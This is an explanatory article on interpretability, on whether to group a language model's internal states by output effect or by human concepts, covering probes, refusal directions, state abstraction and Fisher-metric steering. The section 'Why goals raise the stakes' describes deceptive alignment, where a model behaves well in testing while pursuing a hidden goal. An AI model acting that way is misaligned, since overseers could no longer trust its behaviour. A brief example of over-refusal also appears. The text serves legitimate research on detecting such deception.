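# Should interpretability abstractions follow a model's output space or human concepts?

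## What does it mean to abstract from a neural network?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Researchers can inspect every number the network computes, but there are too many to read, so they sort the network's internal states into a small set of categories and reason about those. Some researchers group states by what they lead the model to do, while others group them by concepts people already have, such as "harmful request" or "deception". The choice affects what an investigator can find, and it matters most when a model may be working towards something its developers did not intend.

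### From text to probabilities

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) write such a model as a function h: Σ* → ℝ^|Σ|, where Σ is the vocabulary and Σ* is the set of all finite strings made from it. The function takes any of these strings and returns one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary item. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, called the output distribution, by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. If only two tokens were possible and one had a logit about 2.9 higher than the other, its probability would be 0.95.

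The network processes text through a stack of layers before producing logits. Each layer performs fixed arithmetic using weights, which are numbers set during training. An activation, also called an internal state, is the list of numbers the network holds at one layer and one token position. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its result to the activation it receives, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns the total at the last position into logits.

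### Many states, few categories

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, has 32 layers and activations 4,096 numbers long. For a prompt of 100 tokens, it computes about 13 million of these numbers to produce a single output distribution. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that this is an odd situation for a science, because an investigator can measure each number exactly, repeat the run perfectly and change any value at will, and still not understand the system. They tie understanding to compression, in that a person who understands some data has a shorter description from which to reproduce or predict it. Compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to follow.

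An abstraction compresses a network's internal states by mapping many of them to one category or value of a simpler description. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define the map as τ: ℝⁿ → {f₀, …, fₘ}, which takes the activations of a group of n neurons to one of a few values. They require the map to be surjective, meaning that every value must have at least one activation that maps to it. Their example is a vision network that recognises rectangles. Some parts detect edges, others detect right angles, and a final part confirms that there are four right angles. Someone who describes the network this way keeps only whether there is a right angle at a given place and discards everything else in the activations.

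Surjectivity is a weak requirement. A map that puts every activation with a positive first number in one category and all the rest in another would satisfy it. An abstraction also needs a criterion for which differences between states to ignore, and each of the two rules from the opening provides one.

An *output-defined abstraction* takes its categories from behavioural equivalence or from measured effects on the output. Two internal states are behaviourally equivalent if they lead the model to the same outputs over a stated set of continuations or interventions (deliberate changes to an input or an activation). A *concept-defined abstraction* takes its categories from human labels. Researchers label a set of inputs, then look for a pattern in the activations that correlates with the label, often by training a small classifier called a probe.

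### Four internal states

The two criteria can give completely different results. Suppose four requests leave a chat model in four different internal states, and the only output of interest is whether the model refuses.

- State A follows a plain request for bomb-making instructions. The probability of refusal is 0.95.
- State B follows the same request inside a cover story. The probability is 0.05.
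- State C follows a request for a cake recipe. The probability is 0.05.
- State D follows the question "how to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. The probability is 0.95.

The Python question is a familiar case of over-refusal. *AOR-Bench* (2026) describes the model in such cases as reacting to the word "kill" and missing its harmless meaning in programming. Human labellers call A and B "harmful request" and C and D "harmless".

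| | Refusal probability 0.95 | Refusal probability 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| **Labelled "harmful request"** | A: bomb instructions, asked plainly | B: bomb instructions, in a cover story |
| **Labelled "harmless"** | D: killing a Python process | C: cake recipe |

The concept-defined abstraction groups the states by row, into {A, B} and {C, D}. The output-defined abstraction groups them by column, into {A, D} and {B, C}. If the four states are equally common, the average probability of refusal is (0.95 + 0.05)/2 = 0.5 for "harmful request" and (0.05 + 0.95)/2 = 0.5 for "harmless", so knowing the label doesn't help predict a refusal. The label carries 0 bits of information about refusal, while the output-defined category carries about 0.71 of a possible 1 bit.

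The output-defined categories are also insufficient on their own, because each column holds one harmful and one harmless request. An investigator who has only those categories cannot tell whether the model refuses the right requests, and needs both groupings to find the two mistakes, B and D.

Ordinary traffic would hide much of this. If A and C each make up 45 per cent of requests, and B and D 5 per cent each, the model refuses 86 per cent of harmful requests and 14 per cent of harmless ones, so the label seems to predict behaviour well. It fails only on the exceptions, which are the cases a safety investigator is looking for.

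Real models show both groupings. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded activations at two positions for the same four kinds of request: refused harmful, accepted harmful, refused harmless and accepted harmless. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations clustered by harmfulness, and harmful requests that the model accepted lay nearer to the refused harmful ones. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the instruction, the activations clustered by refusal, and the accepted harmful requests lay nearer to the accepted harmless ones.

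Zhao and colleagues also extracted one direction in activation space for harmfulness and another for refusal. In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1. Adding either one to the activations could make a model refuse a harmless request, so they needed a test to tell the two apart. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

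The two properties are distinct but related in these models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, removed the refusal direction from the newer open model OLMo-3. The refusal rate fell from 25 per cent to zero, and the model's moral judgements hardly changed. Yet when he copied activations between matched requests, refusal responded to a single direction that represented harm. The zero in the four-state example is therefore an extreme case. In practice, a human label tends to carry some information about behaviour, and the investigator has to measure how much.

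### A role for a component, or a component for a role

The four states came with labels and refusal probabilities, but a researcher studying a real network has neither worked out in advance. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by more than two dozen researchers, divides the field by where the researcher starts. Reverse engineering starts with the network. The researcher breaks it into components, forms a hypothesis about the role of each one, and tests it. Concept-based interpretability starts with a list of human concepts and searches the network for components that correspond to them.

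To study refusal, a reverse engineer might find a direction in the activations, see that pushing along it makes the model refuse, and name it after that effect. A concept-based researcher would instead collect requests that people labelled harmful, train a probe on the activations, and keep the direction the probe learned.

The argument for reverse engineering is that networks often solve problems in ways people do not expect. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise elephants more by hide texture than by shape, and models that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A researcher who began with the concepts "trunk" and "fin" would have missed both strategies. Concept-based work can find only what someone thought to define and label, and a probe can detect a concept in activations that have no causal effect on the output. But concept-based work is attractive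 because it answers the question a person asked, in that person's words.

Reverse engineering has its own problems, starting with the choice of components. Single neurons make poor components because they tend to respond to several unrelated things. Naming the components can then reintroduce human concepts. A common method is to collect the inputs that activate a component most strongly and describe what they share. The review warns that interpreters may project their own concepts onto the model at this step.

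For this reason, the review's division does not exactly match the two criteria for an abstraction. A researcher can describe a component by what activates it or by what happens downstream when it is active. Suppose an unsupervised method finds a component, and a researcher labels it "text about weapons" after reading the inputs that activate it. The resulting category is a human concept even though no human concept guided the search, and nobody has yet measured the component's effect on the output. Sparse features, the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns from activations, are often in this position.

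Even when the starting point is fixed, the evidence can support more than one answer. Méloux and colleagues trained networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough for an exhaustive search through candidate explanations. Several different subnetworks reproduced the behaviour perfectly, a single subnetwork could be interpreted in several ways, and more than one algorithm passed the tests for matching the network's internal steps. No one can run such a search on a large language model, but a larger network leaves more room for rival explanations. Researchers who want a single abstraction may have to choose it by its purpose.

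### Faithful, plausible, usable

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes the aim of interpretability as finding intelligible algorithms that are faithful simplifications of a model's low-level detail. Intelligibility and faithfulness are separate requirements, and a third quality, plausibility, is easy to mistake for either.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a description matches what the model computes and uses. Plausibility is how convincing people find the description. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) illustrates the difference with a text generator trained on human-written explanations to justify another model's decisions. Its output will sound right because training rewarded it for resembling human explanations, but nothing ties that output to how the other model made its decision. The paper argues that an explanation that is plausible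 but unfaithful may be the worst case. In the four-state example, a reader who saw only the bomb request and the cake recipe would readily accept that the model refuses whatever it registers as harmful, but the cover story and the Python question refute that explanation.

Plausible interpretations are easy to produce. Sharkey and colleagues cite work on the language model BERT in which human annotators gave the same directions in activation space very different meanings, depending on which dataset the example sentences came from. A description can also distinguish one state from the others and still be false, as "dangerous request about computers" would be for state D. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this argument about tools that describe activations in English and are scored on whether a second network can reconstruct the activation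 from the description.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two strengths of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. An explanation can be faithful in the first sense but not the second, as with modular addition, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. "It adds the numbers and subtracts 12 if the total is too large" could predict every answer of a network trained on clock arithmetic. But when researchers examined a small transformer that had learned modular addition, they found that it used a method based on Fourier transforms, with no such subtraction.

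Usability is the degree to which a description lets a person, or an automated auditing agent, predict, judge or change the model. A complete printout of the weights is perfectly faithful but useless to a reader. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) gives the example of a rule with a thousand conditions joined by "and", which can be well defined but too much for any human to process. Usability can be measured by how well a description's users perform such tasks. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing whether people understand a property of a model by asking them to predict it on new examples and comparing their answers with the model's own.

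A description can do well on that test even if it looks strange. Few readers would accept the category "bomb instructions and Python processes" as a concept, but anyone who learned to recognise its members would predict the model's response correctly 95 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for someone who relied on the natural-sounding label.

### Why goals raise the stakes

A model has a misaligned goal when its behaviour is organised to bring about an outcome that its developers or users did not intend. This goal may not show in the outputs that developers check. A model might give helpful answers because its goal is to help, or because helpful answers during testing serve some other goal. If the two kinds of model give the same answers on every test prompt, an output-defined abstraction built from those prompts will put them in the same category.

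In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under training while keeping a different goal, as a reason to study internals. They judge that standard safety measures based on behaviour, including training on human feedback and deliberate attempts to provoke bad outputs, are not robust to it. Researchers using an output-defined abstraction can widen the set of continuations and interventions over which they compare states, hoping to include one where a deceptive model and an aligned one diverge. With a concept-defined abstraction, they can try to separate the two directly using a label such as "deception", provided that someone has thought of the right label and can supply reliable examples.

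Even a good label may group states that should be kept separate. A model's activations may carry a "deception" signal both when it processes a story about a liar and when it is about to mislead a user, but only the second state is dangerous. Sharkey and colleagues expect that it will be hard to reliably separate features that recognise deception from mechanisms that cause it. They still think a cruder detector that flags both would be useful, since it would catch the dangerous state. It would also raise false alarms, which an auditor would have to sort out by checking what each flagged state makes the model do.

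## How can internal states be grouped by what they make the model do?

In the four-state example, the bomb request and the Python question shared a category because each led to a refusal with probability 0.95. They would have been in different categories if the comparison had covered the wording of the refusal, or the model's answer to a follow-up question about it. Whether two internal states are behaviourally equivalent depends on how they are compared, so a definition of behavioural equivalence has to specify the comparison.

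### The choices inside the definition

Take two activations, h and h′, that could occur at the same layer and position. The investigator runs the model on a prompt x, overwrites the activation at that position with h, appends a continuation c, and records the output distribution P(· | x, h, c). The prompt matters because later tokens also draw on the activations at other positions. The investigator then repeats the run with h′. The two states are behaviourally equivalent over a test set T, up to a tolerance ε, if

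d(P(· | x, h, c), P(· | x, h′, c)) ≤ ε for every pair (x, c) in T,

where d measures the difference between two distributions. This leaves the investigator to choose which prompts and continuations go into T, how long the continuations are, and how large ε is.

Suppose a user asks a model to remember a word and reply "OK". The word is "apple" in one conversation and "pear" in another. If the investigator looks only at the next token, the model's internal states in the two conversations are equivalent, since that token is "OK" either way. They may stay equivalent over long continuations about the weather, but they stop being equivalent once T includes a continuation that asks for the word.

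If ε is zero, the comparison is exact, and nearly every internal state would be in a category of its own. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) cites findings that different prompts almost always leave a transformer in different internal states, and that much of a prompt can be reconstructed from the next-token distribution alone.

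A tolerance above zero merges more states, but it can leave the groups ambiguous. If three states give refusal probabilities of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58 and the tolerance is 0.05, the second state matches both of the others, but the first and third do not match each other. Sorting the states into categories then requires an extra rule, such as cutting the probabilities into fixed bins, and the bin edges will separate some states with almost identical probabilities.

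### A ladder of abstractions

Researchers in reinforcement learning, who study agents that learn from rewards, faced the same problem when their agents had too many states to plan over. In their standard model, the Markov decision process, an agent in state s picks an action a, receives a reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state with some probability. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay. The optimal action value Q*(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards.

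Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise a ladder of five abstractions that they had set out in a 2006 paper. Three of its rungs matter most here, and Hao, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation*, give their formal definitions. Any two states s₁ and s₂ in the same category must satisfy:

- **Same dynamics and rewards:** for every action a, R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a), and the total probability of moving into each category is the same from both states.
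- **Same action values:** Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every action a.
- **Same best action:** some optimal policy chooses actions with the same probabilities in s₁ and s₂.

Each condition implies the ones below it. Of the other two conditions, one preserves the action values under every policy, and the other preserves the best action and its value.

For example, a delivery robot might be at either of two junctions, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. At both junctions, turning right ends the job with no reward. At junction 1, turning left gives a reward of 1 and ends the job. At junction 2, turning left gives a reward of 0.1 and leads to a depot, where any move gives a reward of 1 and ends the job. Turning left at junction 2 is therefore worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1, the same as at junction 1. If the reward at the depot were only 0.5, turning left at junction 2 would be worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55,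 which is still more than turning right.

| Criterion | Depot pays 1 | Depot pays 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Same dynamics and rewards** | Split | Split |
| **Same action values** | Merged | Split |
| **Same best action** | Merged | Merged |

States in the same best-action category may stop sharing a best action when rewards change. Suppose the depot's reward is 0.5 and someone introduces a toll of 0.7 for turning left at either junction. Left is now worth 0.3 at junction 1 and −0.15 at junction 2, so the robot should still turn left at the first but turn right at the second. An observer who had merged the junctions because the robot turned left at both would not have expected this.

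Walsh and colleagues report a similar weakness in planning. An agent that plans using only the merged states still finds an optimal policy on the other four rungs, but may not find one with best-action categories. In their grid-world example, a state consists of a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. Preserving the action values requires both positions and the colour, because the reward for one action depends on the colour. Preserving the best action requires only the horizontal position. This merges the most states, but an agent that plans with them ends up with a worse policy.

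When states are grouped by approximate agreement, a tolerance that is harmless one step ahead may be too loose over a long run. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, merged states whose optimal action values differed by at most ε. They proved that planning with the merged states reduces value by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². If rewards are between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the total discounted reward can't exceed 10, and the bound reaches 10 at ε = 0.05, where it guarantees nothing. If γ = 0.99, so that the agent looks about ten times further ahead, the bound stops guaranteeing anything at ε = 0.005. These figures are for the worst case, so the actual loss may be smaller.

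### The model's own policy

A language model may not act optimally, and an investigator wants to know what it does, including its mistakes. Hao and colleagues allow for this by replacing the optimal policy π* with any given policy π. Two states may then share a category only if π(a | s₁) = π(a | s₂) for every action a. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token and π is the output distribution, so this condition groups texts that lead to the same next-token probabilities.

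It also groups "apple" with "pear", because it leaves out what happens after the next token. The investigator can fix this by adding the condition on dynamics, which requires two equivalent texts to remain equivalent when the same token is appended to both.

The same requirement applies to abstractions of any computation. Let f be one step of a program acting on its memory m, and let φ be the abstraction. The abstract description can run on its own if there is a simpler step f′ such that φ(f(m)) = f′(φ(m)) for every m, meaning that taking a step and then applying φ gives the same result as applying φ and then taking the simpler step. If the program adds 3 to a whole number, the categories "odd" and "even" meet this condition, because each step turns odd numbers even and even numbers odd. The categories "above 10" and "10 or below" do not, because 5 and 8 start in the same category but become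 8 and 11, which are in different ones.

An abstraction that keeps every detail also meets the condition, as does one that puts all states in a single category, but both are useless. A researcher must therefore also require the abstraction to be small and to keep some information about the output. Abstractions of real networks will usually meet the condition only approximately.

### Causal states

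Computational mechanics, which the physicist James Crutchfield and colleagues developed from the late 1980s, applies this reasoning to streams of symbols. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities to all possible futures:

P(future | history) = P(future | history′).

Two causal states are enough to summarise the infinitely many histories of a source that never produces two 1s in a row and otherwise picks 0 or 1 with equal probability. Histories that end in 0 all give the same probabilities for future sequences, and histories that end in 1 all share a different set of probabilities. The current causal state and the next symbol determine the next causal state, so updating it doesn't require the earlier history. No coarser grouping keeps all the information the past holds about the future.

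For a language model, the histories are prompts and the futures are the texts it might write next. "Apple" and "pear" now fall into different causal states, because in some futures someone asks for the word. In principle the comparison covers every continuation, because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero.

In practice, an investigator has to allow some tolerance, and a comparison of whole futures weights each one by its probability. A difference that appears only after an unusual phrase therefore barely affects the result, however much it matters to an auditor. No one can check every continuation, either, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹ ten-token continuations.

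### Measuring distance by change in output

Another approach measures how much a small change to an activation changes the output, without sorting states into categories. The usual measure of the change in output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when the distributions p and q are identical. For small changes, the divergence has a simple form that can be derived in three steps.

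1. Write the log-probability of token i as log pᵢ = zᵢ − A(z), where z is the list of logits and A(z) = log Σ exp(zⱼ). If the logits change by Δ, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is exactly A(z + Δ) − A(z) − Σ pᵢΔᵢ.
2. The slope of A is p, and its curvature is the matrix H = diag(p) − ppᵀ, known as the Fisher information matrix. For small Δ, A(z + Δ) is therefore about A(z) + Σ pᵢΔᵢ + ½ΔᵀHΔ. Most of the terms cancel and leave KL ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ.
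3. Let J be the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each logit changes with each number in the activation. A small change δ to the activation changes the logits by about Jδ. Substituting this for Δ gives KL ≈ ½δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀHJ.

The matrix G is called the pullback Fisher metric because it carries a measure of distance between outputs back to an earlier layer. The quantity ΔᵀHΔ is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the model's current probabilities. It is therefore zero when every logit rises by the same amount, and close to zero when the only logit that changes belongs to a token with practically zero probability.

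*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves the formula and shows that its error shrinks with the cube of the step size. Picozzi tested it on 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, making small changes at three depths. Across 99 measurements, the ratio of the actual KL divergence to the predicted one had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

For example, suppose a model has two outputs and an activation made of two numbers, h₁ and h₂. The first output's logit is 2h₁ and the second's is 0, so h₂ has no effect. At h₁ = 0, both outputs have probability 0.5. The first logit changes at a rate of 2 along h₁, and the corresponding entry of H is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the h₁ entry of G is 2 × 0.25 × 2 = 1 and the other entries are zero. From there, a step of 0.2 along h₁ produces a KL divergence of about ½ × 0.2² = 0.02 (the exact value is 0.0199). A step of 5 along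 h₂ is 25 times as long but produces a KL divergence of zero.

The equivalence classes of this model are the lines on which h₁ is constant, and G measures movement between these lines. For a real network, *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the directions that J sends to zero as perturbations that don't change the output. It also points out that standard sparse autoencoders minimise ordinary Euclidean error, which treats these directions like any others.

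Wang and colleagues measured how uneven G is. In GPT-2 Small, whose activations are 768 numbers long, the median effective rank (roughly the number of directions with a substantial effect) was between 2 and 17 per cent of 768, depending on the layer. In the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it was below 0.2 per cent of 4,096, or about eight directions. The figure for these larger models comes from an approximation that kept only 50 directions, so it could not have exceeded 1.2 per cent. Even within those 50, a few directions dominated.

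The metric G, as usually computed, fixes the choices in the definition at one prompt and one token ahead. A wider comparison requires averaging G over more prompts or including later tokens.

### What behaviour identifies

Suppose someone multiplies h₁ by 10 throughout the two-output model and divides the weight that reads it by 10. Every output stays the same, but distances between activations along h₁ grow tenfold. The metric is rescaled to match, so a step of 2 in the new units has the same value, 0.02, as a step of 0.2 had before. The same works in a real network for any invertible linear change to a hidden layer, if the next layers undo it.

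Picozzi concludes that we can use a network's behaviour to identify the geometry of its outputs and, under stated mathematical conditions, the subspace from which it reads its predictions, but not its internal coordinates. The distances between outputs for different texts should therefore match across two accurate models of the same language, even if the models' activations look nothing alike.

To test this, Picozzi gave the same 200 sentence openings to ten models, including transformers and recurrent networks, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For each model, he calculated the distance between the output distributions for every pair of openings, then checked how similarly the models ranked the pairs. The mean rank correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.62 when he used distances between middle-layer activations.

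Some of that agreement is unsurprising, since all the models had learned to predict similar text. In a more controlled experiment, three kinds of network were trained on eight pairs of artificial languages. The languages in each pair had the same token frequencies and average unpredictability but different rules. The output geometry changed with the language by almost exactly the expected amount and hardly varied between kinds of network.

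Categories based on outputs can carry over from one model to another, whereas categories based on raw distances between activations may reflect arbitrary details of how a network encodes information. But two networks that behave the same way may still differ in their internal steps or, as a later section discusses, in their goals.

### Steering with the metric

Steering means adding a vector to an activation to change what the model does. It offers a practical test of G, because a good metric should help a researcher change one behaviour while disturbing others as little as possible. Let q be the direction in which a target score rises fastest. Among all steps that raise the score by ρ, to a first approximation, the one that changes the output least is

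δ* = ρ G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q),

with a suitable substitute for the inverse when G has none.

Suppose G has entries of 1 and 0.01 for two directions, and the target score is the sum of the two coordinates. A Euclidean method raises the score by 1 with a step of 0.5 in each direction, for a penalty of about 0.126. The formula gives the same increase with 99 per cent of the step in the second direction, for a penalty of about 0.005, some 25 times smaller.

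Wang and colleagues tried this on three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs". They steered each model until the new form had a set share of the probability, between 0.3 and 0.9, then measured how much the probabilities of unrelated tokens changed. On GPT-2 Small, five existing steering methods caused 1.4 to 6.5 times as much unrelated change at the median as theirs did. On the two larger models, the range was 1.8 to 3.6 in the early and middle layers.

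Those methods differ from FishBack in several ways, so an ablation that replaced only G, using the identity matrix instead, is a better measure of what G contributes. The median ratio was then 1.30 for GPT-2 Small, 1.79 for Llama-3-8B and 2.45 for Qwen3-8B. Using G gave no significant gain at the deepest layers tested in the two larger models, because G is less uneven there and ignoring it has less effect.

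Picozzi found larger effects with other targets, including true statements about capital cities. He calculated in advance how much of an advantage a step based on G should have over a Euclidean one, and compared the prediction with 3,515 measurements across 11 models. The median ratio of measured to predicted advantage was 0.967. When he took many small steps and recalculated G after each one, the Euclidean paths accumulated 11 to 127 times as much KL divergence as the paths based on G. This total includes the intended change, so it is not comparable with the figures from *FishBack*.

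The metric can also rank components by their effect on the output. In 303 trials on a 410-million-parameter model, Picozzi switched off individual sparse features and measured how much the output changed. The change predicted by G had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the actual change, compared with 0.896 for the feature's activation strength.

### Longer paths

To make a larger change, a researcher may want to steer a model along a path from one behaviour to another. Activations for the days of the week lie roughly in a circle, and a straight line from Thursday to Sunday cuts across it. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steered along fitted curves for weekdays, months, letters and ages. They scored each path by how far the model's outputs strayed from those it normally produces. On average,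 the curves scored 2.8 times better than straight lines.

Fitting such a curve requires labelled examples in the right order. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) used the model's outputs instead of labels. They trained a small network to arrange activations so that the distance between any two matched the difference between their output distributions over the possible answers, then looked for the shortest path under that distance. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same four kinds of question. The table gives their scores for how far the outputs strayed from normal (lower is better).

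| Task | Straight line | Labelled curve | Output-based path |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weekdays** | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| **Months** | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| **Letters** | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| **Ages** | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

The output-based path did clearly better than the others on weekdays and months but worse on letters and ages. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the other methods scored well on those larger tasks because they barely changed the model's output. That can't fully explain the result, because on ages all three methods made the target the most likely answer at the end of every path.

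The output-based method's wins are also hard to interpret because it replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation, while the other two methods changed only a 64-dimensional part of it. When Oozeer and colleagues confined their own method to those 64 dimensions, it did no better than a straight line in any of the versions they tested. They did not test a straight line through all 4,096 dimensions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the output-based distance. They also calculated the exact pullback metric for weekdays, and it produced almost the same path as their learned substitute.

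### Plateaus and missing names

The pullback metric is local, meaning it describes the effect of small steps from one particular state. In the two-output model, when h₁ is 3, the first output has a probability of 0.998. Small steps hardly change such a confident prediction, so G is close to zero. A step of −6 along h₁ completely reverses the prediction, but the formula estimates a KL divergence of only about 0.18, while the true value is 5.97.

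Real models have similar plateaus. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved an early activation in Llama-3.1-8B around the weekday circle in equal steps. The output distributions changed little near each of the seven days and rapidly in between. Sensitivity, measured by the size of the Jacobian to a late layer, followed the same pattern, with seven low regions, one for each day. This measure is not quite G. An investigator who measured only the local sensitivity at "Monday" would learn that small changes there have little effect, but not how close the boundary is.

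Picozzi's steering results show the same limit. As he increased the intervention's size, the average ratio of measured to predicted advantage fell from 0.918 to 0.860 and then 0.755. Recalculating G along the way helps, but the investigator still has to choose the steering direction.

Plateaus suggest where to draw the lines between categories. If outputs barely change within a region but change quickly at its edge, the grouping depends less on the exact tolerance. In the weekday experiment, the regions matched a human concept. But Gupta and colleagues had built the circle from prompts that named the days, so they knew what each region meant before they measured it.

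An investigator who starts from outputs alone has no such labels. Picozzi acknowledges that the metric measures what a feature does to the output, not what the feature represents. "States that lead to refusal" is an adequate category name if refusal is the only output of interest. But when the comparison covers the whole output distribution, a category is just a set of activations with similar effects. Someone still has to name that set, and the name may be odd, such as "bomb instructions and Python processes".

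## How can internal states be matched to human concepts?

In a concept-defined abstraction, the researcher starts with named human concepts and has to find out whether anything in the network corresponds to them. The standard tool is the linear probe.

### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to read "harmful request" from a chat model's activations.

1. She writes a rule for what counts as harmful, covering awkward cases such as a bomb request inside a cover story.
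2. She collects 1,000 requests, and people label each one 1 (harmful) or 0 (harmless).
3. She runs the model on each request and saves the activation h at one layer and position, such as the last token of the instruction.
4. She fits a classifier to 800 of the activations. A linear probe computes p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to bring p close to the labels.
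5. She measures the probe's accuracy on the other 200 requests.

If each activation had only two numbers and the probe had w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the activation (2, 1) would give w·h + b = 2 and p = 0.88, so the probe would classify the request as harmful. The activation (1, 2) would give −1 and p = 0.27. The vector w points from the harmless side of the boundary to the harmful side, so the probe also gives a direction for the concept.

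The last step matters because a linear probe has one weight for each dimension of the activation. With 4,096 weights, as in Llama 3.1 8B, it can almost always fit 800 training labels perfectly, even random ones. But high accuracy on held-out requests doesn't establish what the probe detects. If every harmful request in the collection mentions a weapon, a probe that detects weapons will score just as well. Auditors build probes for deception the same way, and a later section covers how well they work.

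A probe may also learn the task with little help from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can only learn such tags by memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, while a small neural-network probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. Selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was 26.0 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the neural-network probe.

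The control can also change which layer seems to represent a concept best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps probes memorise.

Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a baseline for interpreting probe accuracy, but the original control task has weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the task is unnatural and rewards pure memorisation, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but keeps a single tag in the control. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.5 per cent on random tags. It was the least selective probe in the comparison by that measure,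 but another test in the same paper pointed to the opposite conclusion.

A control is more informative when it targets a particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an internal state from a model's chain of thought will work when researchers copy it into another run. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat it, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The labels record the result of an intervention, so probes can also be used for abstractions defined by outputs.

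### From a direction to its effect

Even a selective probe doesn't show whether the model uses the concept. In the four-state example, a perfect probe for "harmful request" would label both the plain bomb request and the disguised one as harmful, although the model refuses only the first.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, combined a human concept with a measurement of its effect. To study "striped" in an image classifier, they collected striped images and random ones and trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, with length 1. They then calculated how fast the logit for a class, such as "zebra", rises when the activation moves along v:

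S(x) = ∇z(h)·v,

where h is the activation for image x, z is the zebra logit and ∇z lists its rate of change with each number in h. If v = (0.6, 0.8) and ∇z = (2, −1), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and a step of 0.1 along v raises the logit by about 0.04.

The overall score is the share of zebra photos for which S is positive. If 80 of 100 photos have a positive S, the score is 0.8, however small the individual effects are. Because even a random set of images produces a vector, Kim and colleagues retrained each concept's vector, typically 500 times against different random images, and kept it only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5. Some results matched common sense, such as the importance of red for fire engines and stripes for zebras.

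The examples determine a concept vector's direction, whatever name the researcher gives the concept. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes. When they ranked pictures of neckties by similarity to a "model women" vector, the top three all showed women. A vector can therefore reflect whatever tends to accompany the concept in the examples. Like the pullback metric, S describes only small steps from the current activation.

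### Present but unused

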